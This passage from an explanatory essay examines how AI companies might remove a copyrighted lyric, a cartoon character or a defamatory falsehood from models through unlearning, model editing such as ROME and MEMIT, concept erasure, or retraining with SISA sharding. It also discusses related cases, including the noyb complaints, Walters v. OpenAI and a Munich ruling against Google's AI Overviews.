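With β at 1, the weight starts at 1. It falls to 0.18 when the passage is a tenth as likely as it was originally, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. Training therefore eases off on text that it has already made unlikely, which is why NPO is more stable. In a simplified model with two categories, Zhang and colleagues proved that the parameters drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO, so the drift slows without stopping. If β is close to zero, NPO behaves like gradient ascent and loses its advantage.

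**Representation misdirection** works inside the network. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it for dangerous knowledge. Language models process text in layers, and each layer turns it into a long list of numbers, or activations, for the next layer to use. The method picks one layer and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces meaningless activations there. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) writes the loss essentially as follows:

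*L* = average over *D*<sub>f</sub> of ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *c***u**‖² + α × (average over *D*<sub>r</sub> of ‖*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) − *h*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)‖²)

*h*<sub>θ</sub>(*x*) is the chosen layer's activations, and *h*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) is the same layer's activations in the original model. The vector **u** is a random direction, fixed in advance, and *c* sets how far along **u** the activations should go. The double bars measure distance. The first term moves the lyric's activations towards the random target, while the second, with weight α, keeps the activations of retained text where they were. Developers have to choose which layer to target and which layers to retrain. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) describes how these choices control whether the change stays local or spreads through the model.

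**Relabelling** is the older method from *Who's Harry Potter?*. It replaces the text's distinctive next words with plausible ordinary ones. Eldan and Russinovich first trained a copy of the model further on the books, so that it became even more likely to continue any passage in their style. They then compared the scores that the two models gave each possible next word:

*v*<sub>generic</sub> = *v*<sub>baseline</sub> − α × ReLU(*v*<sub>reinforced</sub> − *v*<sub>baseline</sub>)

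ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the scores of words that the extra training made more likely. The paper sets α to 5. In the songwriter's line "the harbour lights went out", if "out" scores 8 in the original model and 10 in the reinforced copy, its new score is 8 − 5 × 2 = −2. If "dark" scores 5 in the original and 4 in the copy, it stays at 5 and becomes the new target.

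That formula was not enough for names the original model already predicted with near certainty. Eldan and Russinovich therefore had GPT-4 compile about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the original model on the altered text, used its predictions as the baseline in the formula, and trained the model to make the resulting predictions on the real text. They acknowledge that the books' unusual vocabulary may have made the job easier. A plain lyric about a harbour has few such terms to replace. *Who's Harry Potter?* was an early demonstration, and *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) argued in reply that removing the books was harder than the earlier paper's results suggested.

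Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by what each aims to do. They class gradient ascent, gradient difference and NPO as attempts at removal, and representation misdirection and relabelling as suppression. They warn that methods aimed at removal may in practice only suppress.

### Unlearning one chorus

Suppose the company uses NPO with a retain term to unlearn the songwriter's chorus. It first has to decide which texts belong in the forget set.

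| Text | If the company leaves it out | If the company includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Official lyric page | The chorus probably survives | Some ordinary phrases also become less likely |
| Fan transcriptions with mistakes | The model can rebuild the chorus from them | Fans' own comments may go too |
| Translations | A user can still get the song in German | The model may lose a translator's work, though the translator never complained |
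| Reviews that quote two lines | Those two lines may survive | The critic's opinions and facts about the song may go too |
| Parodies and songs on the same theme | The model keeps them | The model loses lawful works by other people |

The company can limit the damage from reviews and fan pages by applying the loss only to the quoted words. Ren and colleagues describe several methods for selecting passages or individual tokens. Someone still has to mark the quotations, and software that looks for exact matches will miss the misspelled ones.

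The result also depends on the prompts in the forget set. If every example asks for the chorus by the song's title, the model may still recite it after training when someone asks for guitar chords or for the line after "the harbour lights". Varied prompts cover more of these requests, but each type of request the company adds could also make the model worse at answering that type of request about other songs.

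Eldan and Russinovich's forget set contained 2.1 million tokens from the novels and another million from invented discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They warned that this might also make the model forget the Wikipedia article on the books, and suggested reteaching it such material afterwards. Yet the model still named Hogwarts when asked for fictional schools. They guessed that some knowledge survived because the set left out related subjects such as merchandise and the theme park.

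The formal definition puts all the remaining training data in the retain set, but using all of it would take far too much computation, so the company uses a sample. A sample of only news and encyclopedia text would do little to protect other songs about the sea. The company should include similar songs, reviews with the quotations removed, and facts such as who wrote the song and when. Including the facts follows the principle Wei and colleagues apply to news articles, that a takedown should spare them. If the songwriter borrowed a line from an old folk song, the folk song should be in the sample too. The company must also search the sample for stray copies of the chorus, because the retain term would train the model to reproduce them again.

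Next the company sets the strength of the retain term. Zhang and colleagues found that, up to a point, more weight on the retain set improved forgetting as well as retention. In their tests with invented author biographies, forgetting improved as the weight rose from 0 to 2 and worsened as it rose from 2 to 5. They suspect that a moderate weight preserves sentence patterns while NPO removes particular facts. Those weights may not suit a lyric, because the wording itself has to be removed.

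At each training step, the program takes some passages from each set, calculates the combined loss and adjusts the parameters slightly. The company regularly checks how likely the model is to produce the chorus and how well it still handles the material it should keep.

It is hard to know when a model has unlearned enough. Suppose training lowers the probability of each correct token in a 50-token chorus from 99 per cent to 80 per cent. With plain random sampling, the whole chorus appears about once in 70,000 attempts, but a single line of 10 tokens still appears about 11 per cent of the time. If the chatbot always picks the most likely token, as some systems do, it outputs the whole chorus every time. The company therefore has to test the model with the settings its customers use, and check for single lines as well as the complete chorus.

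Ideally, training would stop when the chorus is as predictable to the model as it would be to a retrained model. The company has no retrained model, however, because it chose unlearning to avoid the cost of retraining. It could instead compare the chorus with similar songs written after the model's original training ended, and reasonably stop when the songwriter's lines are about as predictable to the model as lines from those songs. Lines that also appear in the old folk song should stay more predictable.

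Stopping too late does more damage with some methods than with others. When Zhang and colleagues had a model unlearn 1 per cent of the biographies, forgetting under gradient ascent was best at the sixth step and then got much worse. They could find no pattern for predicting the best stopping point in a new case. With NPO, forgetting levelled off and stayed level for several passes through the data, so the company has more time to notice that it should stop. With relabelling, Eldan and Russinovich's main measure of the model's familiarity with the books fell from 0.290 to 0.007 within 80 steps. Another 40 steps did not lower it further, but scores on most of their general tests fell slightly.

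Even successful unlearning can leave a model giving false answers about the material. Zhang and colleagues found that models trained using NPO with a retain term gave fluent but wrong answers about what they had unlearned, and the relabelled Llama described Harry Potter as a British actor, writer and director. A chatbot that has unlearned the chorus may invent another one and attribute it to the songwriter. An invented answer about a real person could be defamatory. The company could add refusal training, but it would then depend partly on suppression again.

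The company will also have to repeat all this for the next song. Ren and colleagues list repeated requests among the main obstacles to practical use, since each run starts from a model that earlier runs have altered. Processing many songs together would reduce the number of runs, but the first songwriter would have to wait.

Unlearning is less useful in a case like Blackburn's, where the false statement may not have come from any document, in which case there would be no training data to put in the forget set. Marino and colleagues note that unlearning can only remove information from a model.

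### What developers have said

No developer appears to have said publicly that it used unlearning to answer a legal demand. Two Microsoft researchers presented *Who's Harry Potter?* as a proof of concept. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested unlearning as an opt-out for systems that generate music from text descriptions. They call it the first such application and describe their results as preliminary.

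The usual practice for personal data seems to be different. Kota, a senior product manager at Microsoft, writes in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining* that privacy teams delete the source data and exclude the person from future training, but don't retrain models that have already learned from the data. Kota considers unlearning "not yet reliable or verifiable enough to anchor compliance", and acknowledges that regulators have not tested the practice of leaving models as they are in enforcement. The argument against retraining applies only if the training was lawful, the request comes from one person, and tests show that the model isn't memorising or leaking data. A chatbot that recites the songwriter's chorus doesn't meet the last condition.

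Some AI companies make bigger promises when they want a licence. In *Human Made, Human Paid*, The Trichordist, a blog that campaigns for artists' rights, gives the usual pitch to musicians as "we can always take it back out later", but doesn't name a company. Chris Castle of MusicTechPolicy replies, in Houghton's *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (2026), that a promise to remove works from future training doesn't prove that an existing model has forgotten them. Castle has set up a research hub where musicians can check such claims.

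Lawyers could base a demand for unlearning on restitution, the principle that a wrongdoer should put things back as they were. Farella Braun + Martel's *Machine Unlearning*, an undated note, suggests that courts might adopt unlearning if it becomes practical and affordable, but says that it had not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions. The order against Suno forbids the company from storing the songs as parameters in Germany but does not specify how it should comply.

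## The view that a false statement or a character can be edited out

Some complainants object to a single association in the model, not to any document. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a journalist who had reported on trials for years, and whom ChatGPT described as a criminal because it mixed up the reporter with the cases. Unlearning would suit this journalist badly because the forget set would consist largely of the journalist's own articles, so the model would lose information about the trials along with the mistake. A filter on the name would hide the journalist's whole career. Model editing targets only the mistake, by changing what the model predicts after the name.

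An edit needs only the wrong statement and its replacement, not training data, so a company can attempt one even when the model invented the claim, as Gemma apparently did with Senator Blackburn. Edits are also fast. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) reports that 10,000 of them took about nine hours on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, or roughly three seconds each. Editing also has legal appeal in Europe, where Article 16 of the GDPR gives people a right to rectification of inaccurate data. An edit can replace a false statement with a true one, which forgetting cannot do.

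The owner of a cartoon mouse may want an equally narrow change, so that the model no longer produces the character when a prompt names it. The owner has no claim on other cartoon mice.

### Where ROME looks for a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known editing method, rank-one model editing, or ROME. The method is based on an account of how a language model recalls facts. Each layer has an attention part, which copies information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part contains two matrices, or tables of parameters. The first turns the token's activations into a list of numbers, the key *k*. The second, *W*, turns the key into another list, the value *v* = *Wk*, which the layer adds to the token's activations.

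ROME treats *W* as a store of keys and values. Each key represents a subject, such as the Space Needle, and its value contains what the model has learned about that subject, such as that it is in Seattle.

To find the right layer, Meng and colleagues ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They then added random noise to the tokens of the name, so the model usually stopped giving the right answer. They repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one internal state to its original value. If restoring a state brought "Seattle" back, that state helped carry the fact.

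They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, the feed-forward parts mattered much more than attention, so ROME edits the feed-forward part of one middle layer.

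### The rank-one update

ROME first computes a key, *k*∗, for the subject. It puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, records the key at the name's last token each time, and averages these keys so that the edit doesn't depend on one particular sentence.

To find the new value, *v*∗, the software searches for a list of numbers that would make the model give the new answer if the layer produced it. This search doesn't change any parameters. A second term in the search penalises changes to how the model completes "The Space Needle is a", so that an edit to the tower's location doesn't also change the model's description of what it is.

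The last step changes *W* so that the key retrieves the new value:

*W*′ = *W* + Λ(*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗)<sup>T</sup>, where Λ = (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) / ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗)<sup>T</sup>*k*∗)

*C* records how strongly the model's existing keys use each direction, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. The T turns a column of numbers into a row. Multiplying the new matrix by the key confirms that the edit works:

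*W*′*k*∗ = *Wk*∗ + Λ × ((*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗)<sup>T</sup>*k*∗) = *Wk*∗ + (*v*∗ − *Wk*∗) = *v*∗

The product (*C*<sup>−1</sup>*k*∗)<sup>T</sup>*k*∗ is a single number, so it cancels the same number in the denominator of Λ. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column of numbers multiplied by one row.

*C* helps protect the other facts in the layer. Suppose each key has only two numbers and existing keys use the first direction heavily, so that *C* has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If *k*∗ is (1, 1), another subject whose key is (1, 0) receives 20 per cent of the change, and one whose key is (0, 1) receives 80 per cent. Without *C*, each would receive half. The formula shifts the damage towards directions that few existing facts use, but it can't always prevent it.

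Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting false statements, such as that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. They counted how often the edited model preferred the new answer to the old one, both for the edited statement and for rephrasings of it. They also checked whether the model's answers about similar subjects had stayed the same. The results on GPT-J were as follows.

| Method | New answer preferred (%) | Same, for rephrasings (%) | Similar subjects still correct (%) |
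|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Ordinary further training | 100.0 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

Ordinary further training changed the fact but also changed the answer for almost all neighbouring subjects, while ROME left most of those answers unchanged. This is good evidence that an edit can be narrow. But these percentages don't measure everything a defamed person needs, because a model can prefer the new answer and still give the old one fairly often. After a ROME edit, the new answer was on average 99 percentage points more likely than the old one for the edited statement, and 74 points more likely for rephrasings.

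### From one edit to thousands

A company that accepts correction requests will receive more than one. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME into MEMIT, which inserts many facts together. MEMIT puts the new keys side by side in a matrix *K*<sub>1</sub> and the new values in *M*<sub>1</sub>, and changes *W* by

Δ = (*M*<sub>1</sub> − *WK*<sub>1</sub>)*K*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>(*C*<sub>0</sub> + *K*<sub>1</sub>*K*<sub>1</sub><sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

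*C*<sub>0</sub> has the same role as *C*, but is multiplied by a number that sets how much the old facts count. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME forces the new key to retrieve exactly the new value, whereas MEMIT only minimises the total squared error across old and new facts. A single MEMIT edit may therefore miss the new value slightly, but the formula can handle a whole batch of edits.

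MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It calculates the target activations after layer 8, then changes layer 3 to make up a sixth of the difference from the current activations. It measures the difference again, changes layer 4 to make up a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 makes up the rest.

After 10,000 edits, GPT-J gave the new answer 96.7 per cent of the time, and 89.7 per cent of the time when the prompt was reworded. Its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0 to 26.6 per cent. Making the same edits one after another with ROME badly damaged the model, reducing its accuracy on unrelated facts to 0.9 per cent.

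Complaints arrive over months, not in one batch, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that repeated single edits with MEMIT also steadily damage neighbouring facts. Some later editing methods try to prevent this by restricting the update to directions that existing keys don't use. If *K*<sub>0</sub> holds the old keys, these methods construct a matrix *P* for which *PK*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and change *W* by Δ*P* instead of Δ. The old keys then retrieve exactly what they did before, since (*W* + Δ*P*)*K*<sub>0</sub> = *WK*<sub>0</sub>. *CaseEdit* (2025) applies this technique, null-space constrained editing, to small language models. In practice *K*<sub>0</sub> holds only a sample of the old keys, and these leave few directions completely unused, so the protection is approximate.

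Another editor, SERAC, leaves the original parameters unchanged and uses a separate set to answer questions about corrected facts. A company could call that an edit, but anyone who ran the original parameters alone would still get the false statement.

Most of this evidence comes from small, old models. *CounterMoral* (2026) still ran its main editing experiments on GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, and tested only ROME on the larger Llama 2. The mathematics also applies to bigger models, but the success rates may differ.

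### What to write about someone who did nothing

Suppose a chatbot completes "Mira Halden went to prison for" with "fraud", but Halden is a head teacher who has never broken the law. In model editing, Halden is the subject, going to prison is the relation, and fraud is the object to replace. A replacement is hard to choose because naming any other crime would also be false.

An edit about the Space Needle can insert the true city, but there is no real offence to insert for Halden, and "went to prison for nothing" would suggest that Halden was the victim of a miscarriage of justice. The company could insert "has never been to prison" instead, but it would then be making a claim that it hasn't checked and that might later become false. A reader who had asked only about Halden's school might also wonder why the chatbot mentioned prison.

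A third choice is the value that the layer produces for names the model doesn't know. This is closest to how the model would behave if it had never formed the association. But it will often fail, because models guess about unfamiliar names. Meng and colleagues warn that even after a successful edit, a model makes up plausible new facts that are probably false. If Castro is right that Gemma gave nearly the same answer about several senators, the accusation was Gemma's ordinary guess.

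The safest replacement is probably an answer that the model has no reliable information about any offence by Halden. Inserting this answer works like refusal training for one name and one subject, so it is partly suppression. It also differs from the published tests described above, which mostly insert a short answer such as a city or a profession.

ROME's standard settings also need changing. The term that keeps the model's completion of "The Space Needle is a" stable would do the same for "Mira Halden is a". If the model completes that with "convicted fraudster", the edit would preserve the false claim it should remove.

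Even a well-chosen edit has to work however the question is phrased. The results for rephrasings are encouraging, but they concern questions that use the same name. "The head of Eastfield School" produces a different key, and so may "Ms Halden". The ROME and MEMIT benchmarks are also in English. A German question may spell the name the same way and so produce a similar key, but a Russian question would spell it in Cyrillic and may miss the edit entirely, so the company would have to test each language.

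Correcting answers that depend on inference is harder still. Meng and colleagues note that ROME's edits work in one direction, so editing a model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its answer about Seattle's best-known landmark. After an edit about Halden, the chatbot might still name her when someone asks which head teacher stole the school's money. It might also keep advising parents not to trust her, because advice about trust is a separate association. The edit also applies to everyone called Mira Halden, including one who did go to prison. Later tests of whether edits spread to related answers affect how much a company can promise.

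### Characters and faces

Image models need a different technique, concept erasure. Most of them are diffusion models, which begin with random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current picture *x*. This prediction is written *n*(*x*) without a prompt and *n*(*x*, *c*) with a prompt *c*. The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt changes the picture.

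One method trains the model to go the other way. Mandal and Gottwald (2025), in *UNO*, credit it to work by Gandikota and colleagues in 2023. A frozen copy of the original model supplies the target, and the company trains a second copy to predict that target whenever the prompt contains the character's name:

target = *n*(*x*) − *s* × (*n*(*x*, *c*) − *n*(*x*))

The number *s* sets the strength. If the prediction for one pixel is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it, and *s* is 1, the target is −0.1. Using the character's name in a prompt now pushes the picture away from the character. The company needs only the name, not the training pictures, which helps when nobody knows which ones the model learned Mickey Mouse from.

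The other method calculates the change directly, as MEMIT does. A text encoder turns the words of a prompt into lists of numbers, and the parts of the image network that read them, the cross-attention layers, multiply those lists by matrices. The company chooses a new output for each name it wants to erase, usually the output for a blander phrase, and lists other phrases whose outputs should stay the same. The new matrix *W*′ then minimises

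(sum over erased phrases of ‖*W*′*c* − *v*∗‖²) + (sum over kept phrases of ‖*W*′*c* − *Wc*‖²)

Here *c* is the encoded phrase and *v*∗ is its new output. The solution is a formula, so the company doesn't have to train the model further.

If Mickey Mouse dominates the cartoon mice in the training data, replacing his name with the blander phrase "a cartoon mouse" may still produce Mickey, and the company will have to choose something more general, perhaps "a cartoon animal". A user can also leave out the name and ask for a cheerful mouse with round black ears and red shorts. Adding that description to the list would catch the request but might also distort images of other cartoon mice. The cross-attention method changes only how the model processes text, so it does little when a user uploads a picture of Mickey and asks for a new pose.

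Uploaded images matter even more for a real person's likeness. Grok's users supplied photographs of the women they wanted to undress, and erasing the women's names from the model would not have stopped them. Erasing names is better suited to celebrities, whose faces a model can draw from the name alone. Even then, a user may get the face by describing the person's office or most famous role, and cartoonists can no longer use the model for lawful satire.

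In their own experiments, Mandal and Gottwald edited broad classes rather than individuals. They made one model replace labradors with golden retrievers, and removed male faces or eyeglasses from models that generate portraits. They found signs that the face data remained in the parameters.

### Two complaints about ChatGPT

A date of birth is a much easier correction than Halden's, because it has one subject, one relation and one true value. In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. The public figure was noyb's founder, Max Schrems, as he confirmed in Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024).

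Schrems had asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date. It could block prompts containing his name, but that would block all information about him. ROME had changed single facts in research models two years earlier, so the correction was possible in principle. No published test shows whether OpenAI could have made it safely in ChatGPT.

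noyb asked the authority to investigate ChatGPT's accuracy, order OpenAI to disclose the data it held on Schrems, bring its processing into line with the law and impose a fine. Schrems received a reply about the data in June 2024, which noyb considered incomplete. The Austrian authority tried conciliation, and the case then moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its main European establishment. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* lists it as still pending a year and seven months after filing.

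The second, far more serious complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who is not a public figure. When Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was, giving his name, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons. Holmen complained to OpenAI and got a standard reply.

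In March 2025, noyb (2025) asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and "fine-tune" the model so that it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also requested a temporary restriction on OpenAI's processing of Holmen's data and suggested a fine. Fine-tuning is further training, which may or may not include an edit. An editor would have had to change several associations, since the murders, the attempted murder and the prison sentence are separate claims.

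By then the false story had stopped appearing, apparently without any editing of the model. ChatGPT had begun searching the web when users asked about people, a change OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces GDPR complaint over ChatGPT's defamatory AI hallucinations*. Search gave Holmen most of the practical benefit of a correction, but only when ChatGPT uses it.

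noyb thinks this isn't enough. In noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), it argues that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as well as data it shows to others, so hiding a falsehood doesn't correct it. It adds that Holmen can't be completely certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the model. On that reasoning, the fine-tuning it requested would not give Holmen certainty either. The argument also assumes that the model holds the false story as data, which is a disputed point in the law on erasure. The Irish authority now leads this case too, and noyb lists no decision a year and eight months after filing.

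### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters, an American radio host, sued OpenAI in Georgia for damages. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT wrongly said that Walters was accused of embezzling the group's money. Riehl doubted the answer and found within 90 minutes that it was false.

OpenAI won in May 2025. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes the court's three grounds. A reader in Riehl's position, who had seen repeated warnings about errors, could not have taken the output as fact. Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault under either the negligence standard or the stricter test for public figures. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. Punitive damages were unavailable partly because Walters had never asked OpenAI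 for a retraction.

Walters recovered nothing, so the court did not have to decide what a proper correction would have been. Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case* (2025) reports that a brief from a New York University law clinic had urged the court to ask whether another design would have prevented the falsehood. An edit might not have prevented it, because the lawsuit was newer than the information in the version of ChatGPT that Riehl used. The model had probably not stored a false fact about the lawsuit, but generated one while summarising an unfamiliar document.

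Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks the result was right on its facts but expects harder cases, in which readers believe the output and pass it on. Tedone also expects the court's reliance on warnings to look weaker as people trust chatbots more.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

Two German publishing companies did better against Google in May 2026. In January, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had included claims that the publishers were known for dubious business practices and were linked to firms that trap people in subscriptions. The page cited first in the summaries didn't mention the publishers.

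The publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February by letter and email. Google answered that it couldn't process the emailed complaint and referred the lawyer to an online form. The publishers used the form, and three weeks later Google asked for more information. A search on 10 February had meanwhile produced a similar summary. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) gives this chronology.

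The court granted most of the injunction the publishers sought against the false claims. It refused to prohibit two statements because the publishers had not proved that one, about a debt collection agency, was untrue, and the other did not appear in either summary. Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation and must pay 80 per cent of the costs.

The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, not as search results, according to the editors' headnotes to the published judgment, LG München I (2026). Google therefore could not rely on the protection that German law gives search engines. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the falsehood ordinary but the theory of liability highly unusual. The court thought that Google could have checked each summary against the pages it cited. Checking outputs this way seems a better remedy here than editing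 the model, because the false connection appeared in none of the sources and may have arisen only when the model combined them.

According to a translation of the judgment from PPC Land (2026), later summaries said that readers should not confuse the publisher with the dubious firm. This correction was accurate, but it kept the publisher's name next to the accusation. Telling people that Halden has never been to prison has the same problem.

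Google also argued that an update to its machine learning had already removed the disputed texts, so an injunction was unnecessary. The court disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise backed by a penalty and the false claims might reappear. A court could reject the same argument from a company that edits its model in response to a German complaint. The order prohibits the statements without prescribing a method, so Google can filter, edit or check its summaries, but it bears the risk if its choice fails. Google told reporters it would appeal, according to Security Management.

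## The view that only retraining or withdrawal counts

Nobody can pick out the lyric's share of a model's parameters and delete it. On the strictest view, a company can therefore comply with the songwriter's demand only by training a new model on a dataset without the lyric or by taking the old model out of service.

Even defenders of unlearning measure success against retraining from scratch, which researchers often call the "gold standard". A songwriter can therefore reasonably ask for a retrained model instead of a substitute.

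The view also has a legal version, in which unlawful copying is a completed act that no later change to the model can cure.

### The no-retroactive-cure argument

Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the legal case by attacking an assumption they call output equivalence. Engineers often assume that if a model behaves as though it had never learned from the contested data, the law should treat it as compliant. Utsunomiya and colleagues grant them the best case, in which filters or changes to the parameters work perfectly:

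*P*<sub>modified</sub>(*y*|*x*) = *P*<sub>retrained</sub>(*y*|*x*), for every prompt *x* and every answer *y*

If a model retrained without the lyric would produce the chorus once in a billion attempts, the modified model would too. Some argue that the company would still be liable.

Supporters of this view start from the premise that training on a work without permission infringes copyright. Downloading a song puts a copy on the company's server, and training makes more copies in the computer's working memory. On this view, the infringement is complete as soon as the company makes a copy. Deleting the file later may reduce the damages, but it doesn't undo the infringement.

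Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that the parameters can themselves be a copy. Under US law, a copy must be fixed in a stable medium, and people must be able to perceive the work in it, with the help of a machine if necessary. Parameters are stored in a file on a disk, and a machine may be able to reconstruct the lyric from them even when a filter hides it from users. The company also keeps what it gained by avoiding the licence fee and reaching the market sooner. Utsunomiya and colleagues want courts to take those gains away, in some cases through remedies that apply to the model itself. They add that a licence or a website's terms can forbid training even where copyright law allows it.

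The point about completed acts is sound, but it applies to retraining too, so it doesn't establish that only retraining or withdrawal counts. A company that trains a new model without the lyric has still copied the lyric for the old one, and no remedy would count as compliance if compliance required undoing past acts.

A takedown demand is mostly about future conduct. A judge can award damages for past copying and separately order a company to stop reproducing a song's lyrics, and compliance with that order depends on its wording. A good filter may satisfy an order against reproducing the lyrics, but not one against storing them as parameters, such as the Munich order against Suno. Utsunomiya and colleagues present their paper as a reply to Marino and colleagues, but the two papers are compatible on this point, because Marino and colleagues claim only that unlearning helps prevent further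 breaches.

The argument about parameters also fits badly with the assumption of perfect equivalence. If a company achieved perfect equivalence by changing the parameters, no prompt could produce the lyric more often from the modified model than from a model that never saw it. Anyone trying to recover the lyric would have to study the parameters or train the model further. The argument is much stronger against a filter, which leaves the lyric in the underlying model. It also has some force against real unlearning, because nobody has shown that a large language model can unlearn perfectly.

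Courts have not settled the starting premise either. Utsunomiya and colleagues cite *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit by book authors, because Judge William Alsup declined to excuse Anthropic's use of pirated libraries. But he also held that AI companies can train on books they have bought legally, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). Bogen and colleagues note that in the most similar earlier cases, American courts held that intermediate copies made to generate new outputs were fair use. The EU and Japan have conditional copyright exceptions for data analysis.

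Utsunomiya and colleagues reply that generative models compete with the works they learn from, whereas Google's book search sent readers to the originals. That reply is stronger for a chatbot that replaces a lyric website than for one that mostly writes software. If the training was lawful, it needs no remedy, and the songwriter can complain only about what the model now stores or produces.

### What retraining costs

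A company that retrains from scratch must start with random parameters, because the lyric influenced the old ones. It must then repeat the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot, including refusal training, and test the result. Bogen and colleagues add that the company must give up any benefit from existing models that learned from the lyric. That would presumably include training text those models wrote.

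The most expensive training run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as the run for GPT-4 in 2023, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI that Poleg charts in *The price of the frontier*. The estimates are in 2023 dollars and are quite uncertain. Smaller models cost much less to train. In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if the trend in costs continued.

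Retraining a model costs only part of what the company spent to develop it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for the models it released. Much of the rest paid for experiments whose results the company still has.

If one retraining run costs $300 million, retraining for the songwriter alone would cost that much for one song. If the company waited until it had 10,000 complaints and dealt with them in one run, each would cost $30,000. Bogen and colleagues mention such batching for personal data, but point out that a company might still have to retrain the same model many times. The people who complained first would also wait longest, and data protection laws often set a deadline for deletion.

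### Exact unlearning by shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed a way to get the same guarantee with less computation, called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated). The company divides its training data into shards that don't overlap and trains a separate model on each, with no information exchanged between the models. It also divides each shard into slices, adds them to the training one at a time, and saves the model's parameters before each addition. When a user sends a query, the system combines the outputs of all the models, for example by majority vote.

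If the lyric appears in only one shard, only that shard's model has learned from it. With 20 equal shards, the company retrains at most 5 per cent of the system, assuming that training time grows in proportion to the amount of data. Dividing each shard into slices reduces the retraining further. If the lyric is in the eighth of ten slices, the company reloads the parameters it saved after the seventh and repeats only the last three stages.

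The saving shrinks quickly as deletions add up. One random deletion has a 95 per cent chance of missing any particular shard, so the number of shards that ten random deletions are expected to touch is

20 × (1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 8

The company would then have to retrain about 40 per cent of the system. A widely copied lyric would require more retraining, because a single complaint covers many documents. If 100 fan pages, reviews and forum posts containing the chorus are distributed at random among the shards, the same formula gives 19.9 affected shards, so the company would have to retrain practically the whole system for one song. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists the burden of handling requests that affect several shards at once among SISA's limitations.

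To put all the copies of each song in the same shard before training, the company would have to recognise every misspelled transcription and partial quotation before anyone had complained.

SISA may also make the chatbot worse. *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) explains that SISA can delete data quickly without hurting accuracy on simple tasks, but needs additional methods to limit the loss of accuracy on complex ones. With 20 shards, each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, which seriously handicaps language models because they benefit so much from scale. The company also has to run 20 models for every answer.

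A company can't apply the method to a finished model. All the training data shaped the model's single set of parameters together, and dividing the dataset afterwards doesn't separate those influences. The company would have to train 20 new models, one on each shard, and so pay for the full retraining it wanted to avoid. Bogen and colleagues give Meta's Llama 3 405B as an example of a model for which it is too late to use the method.

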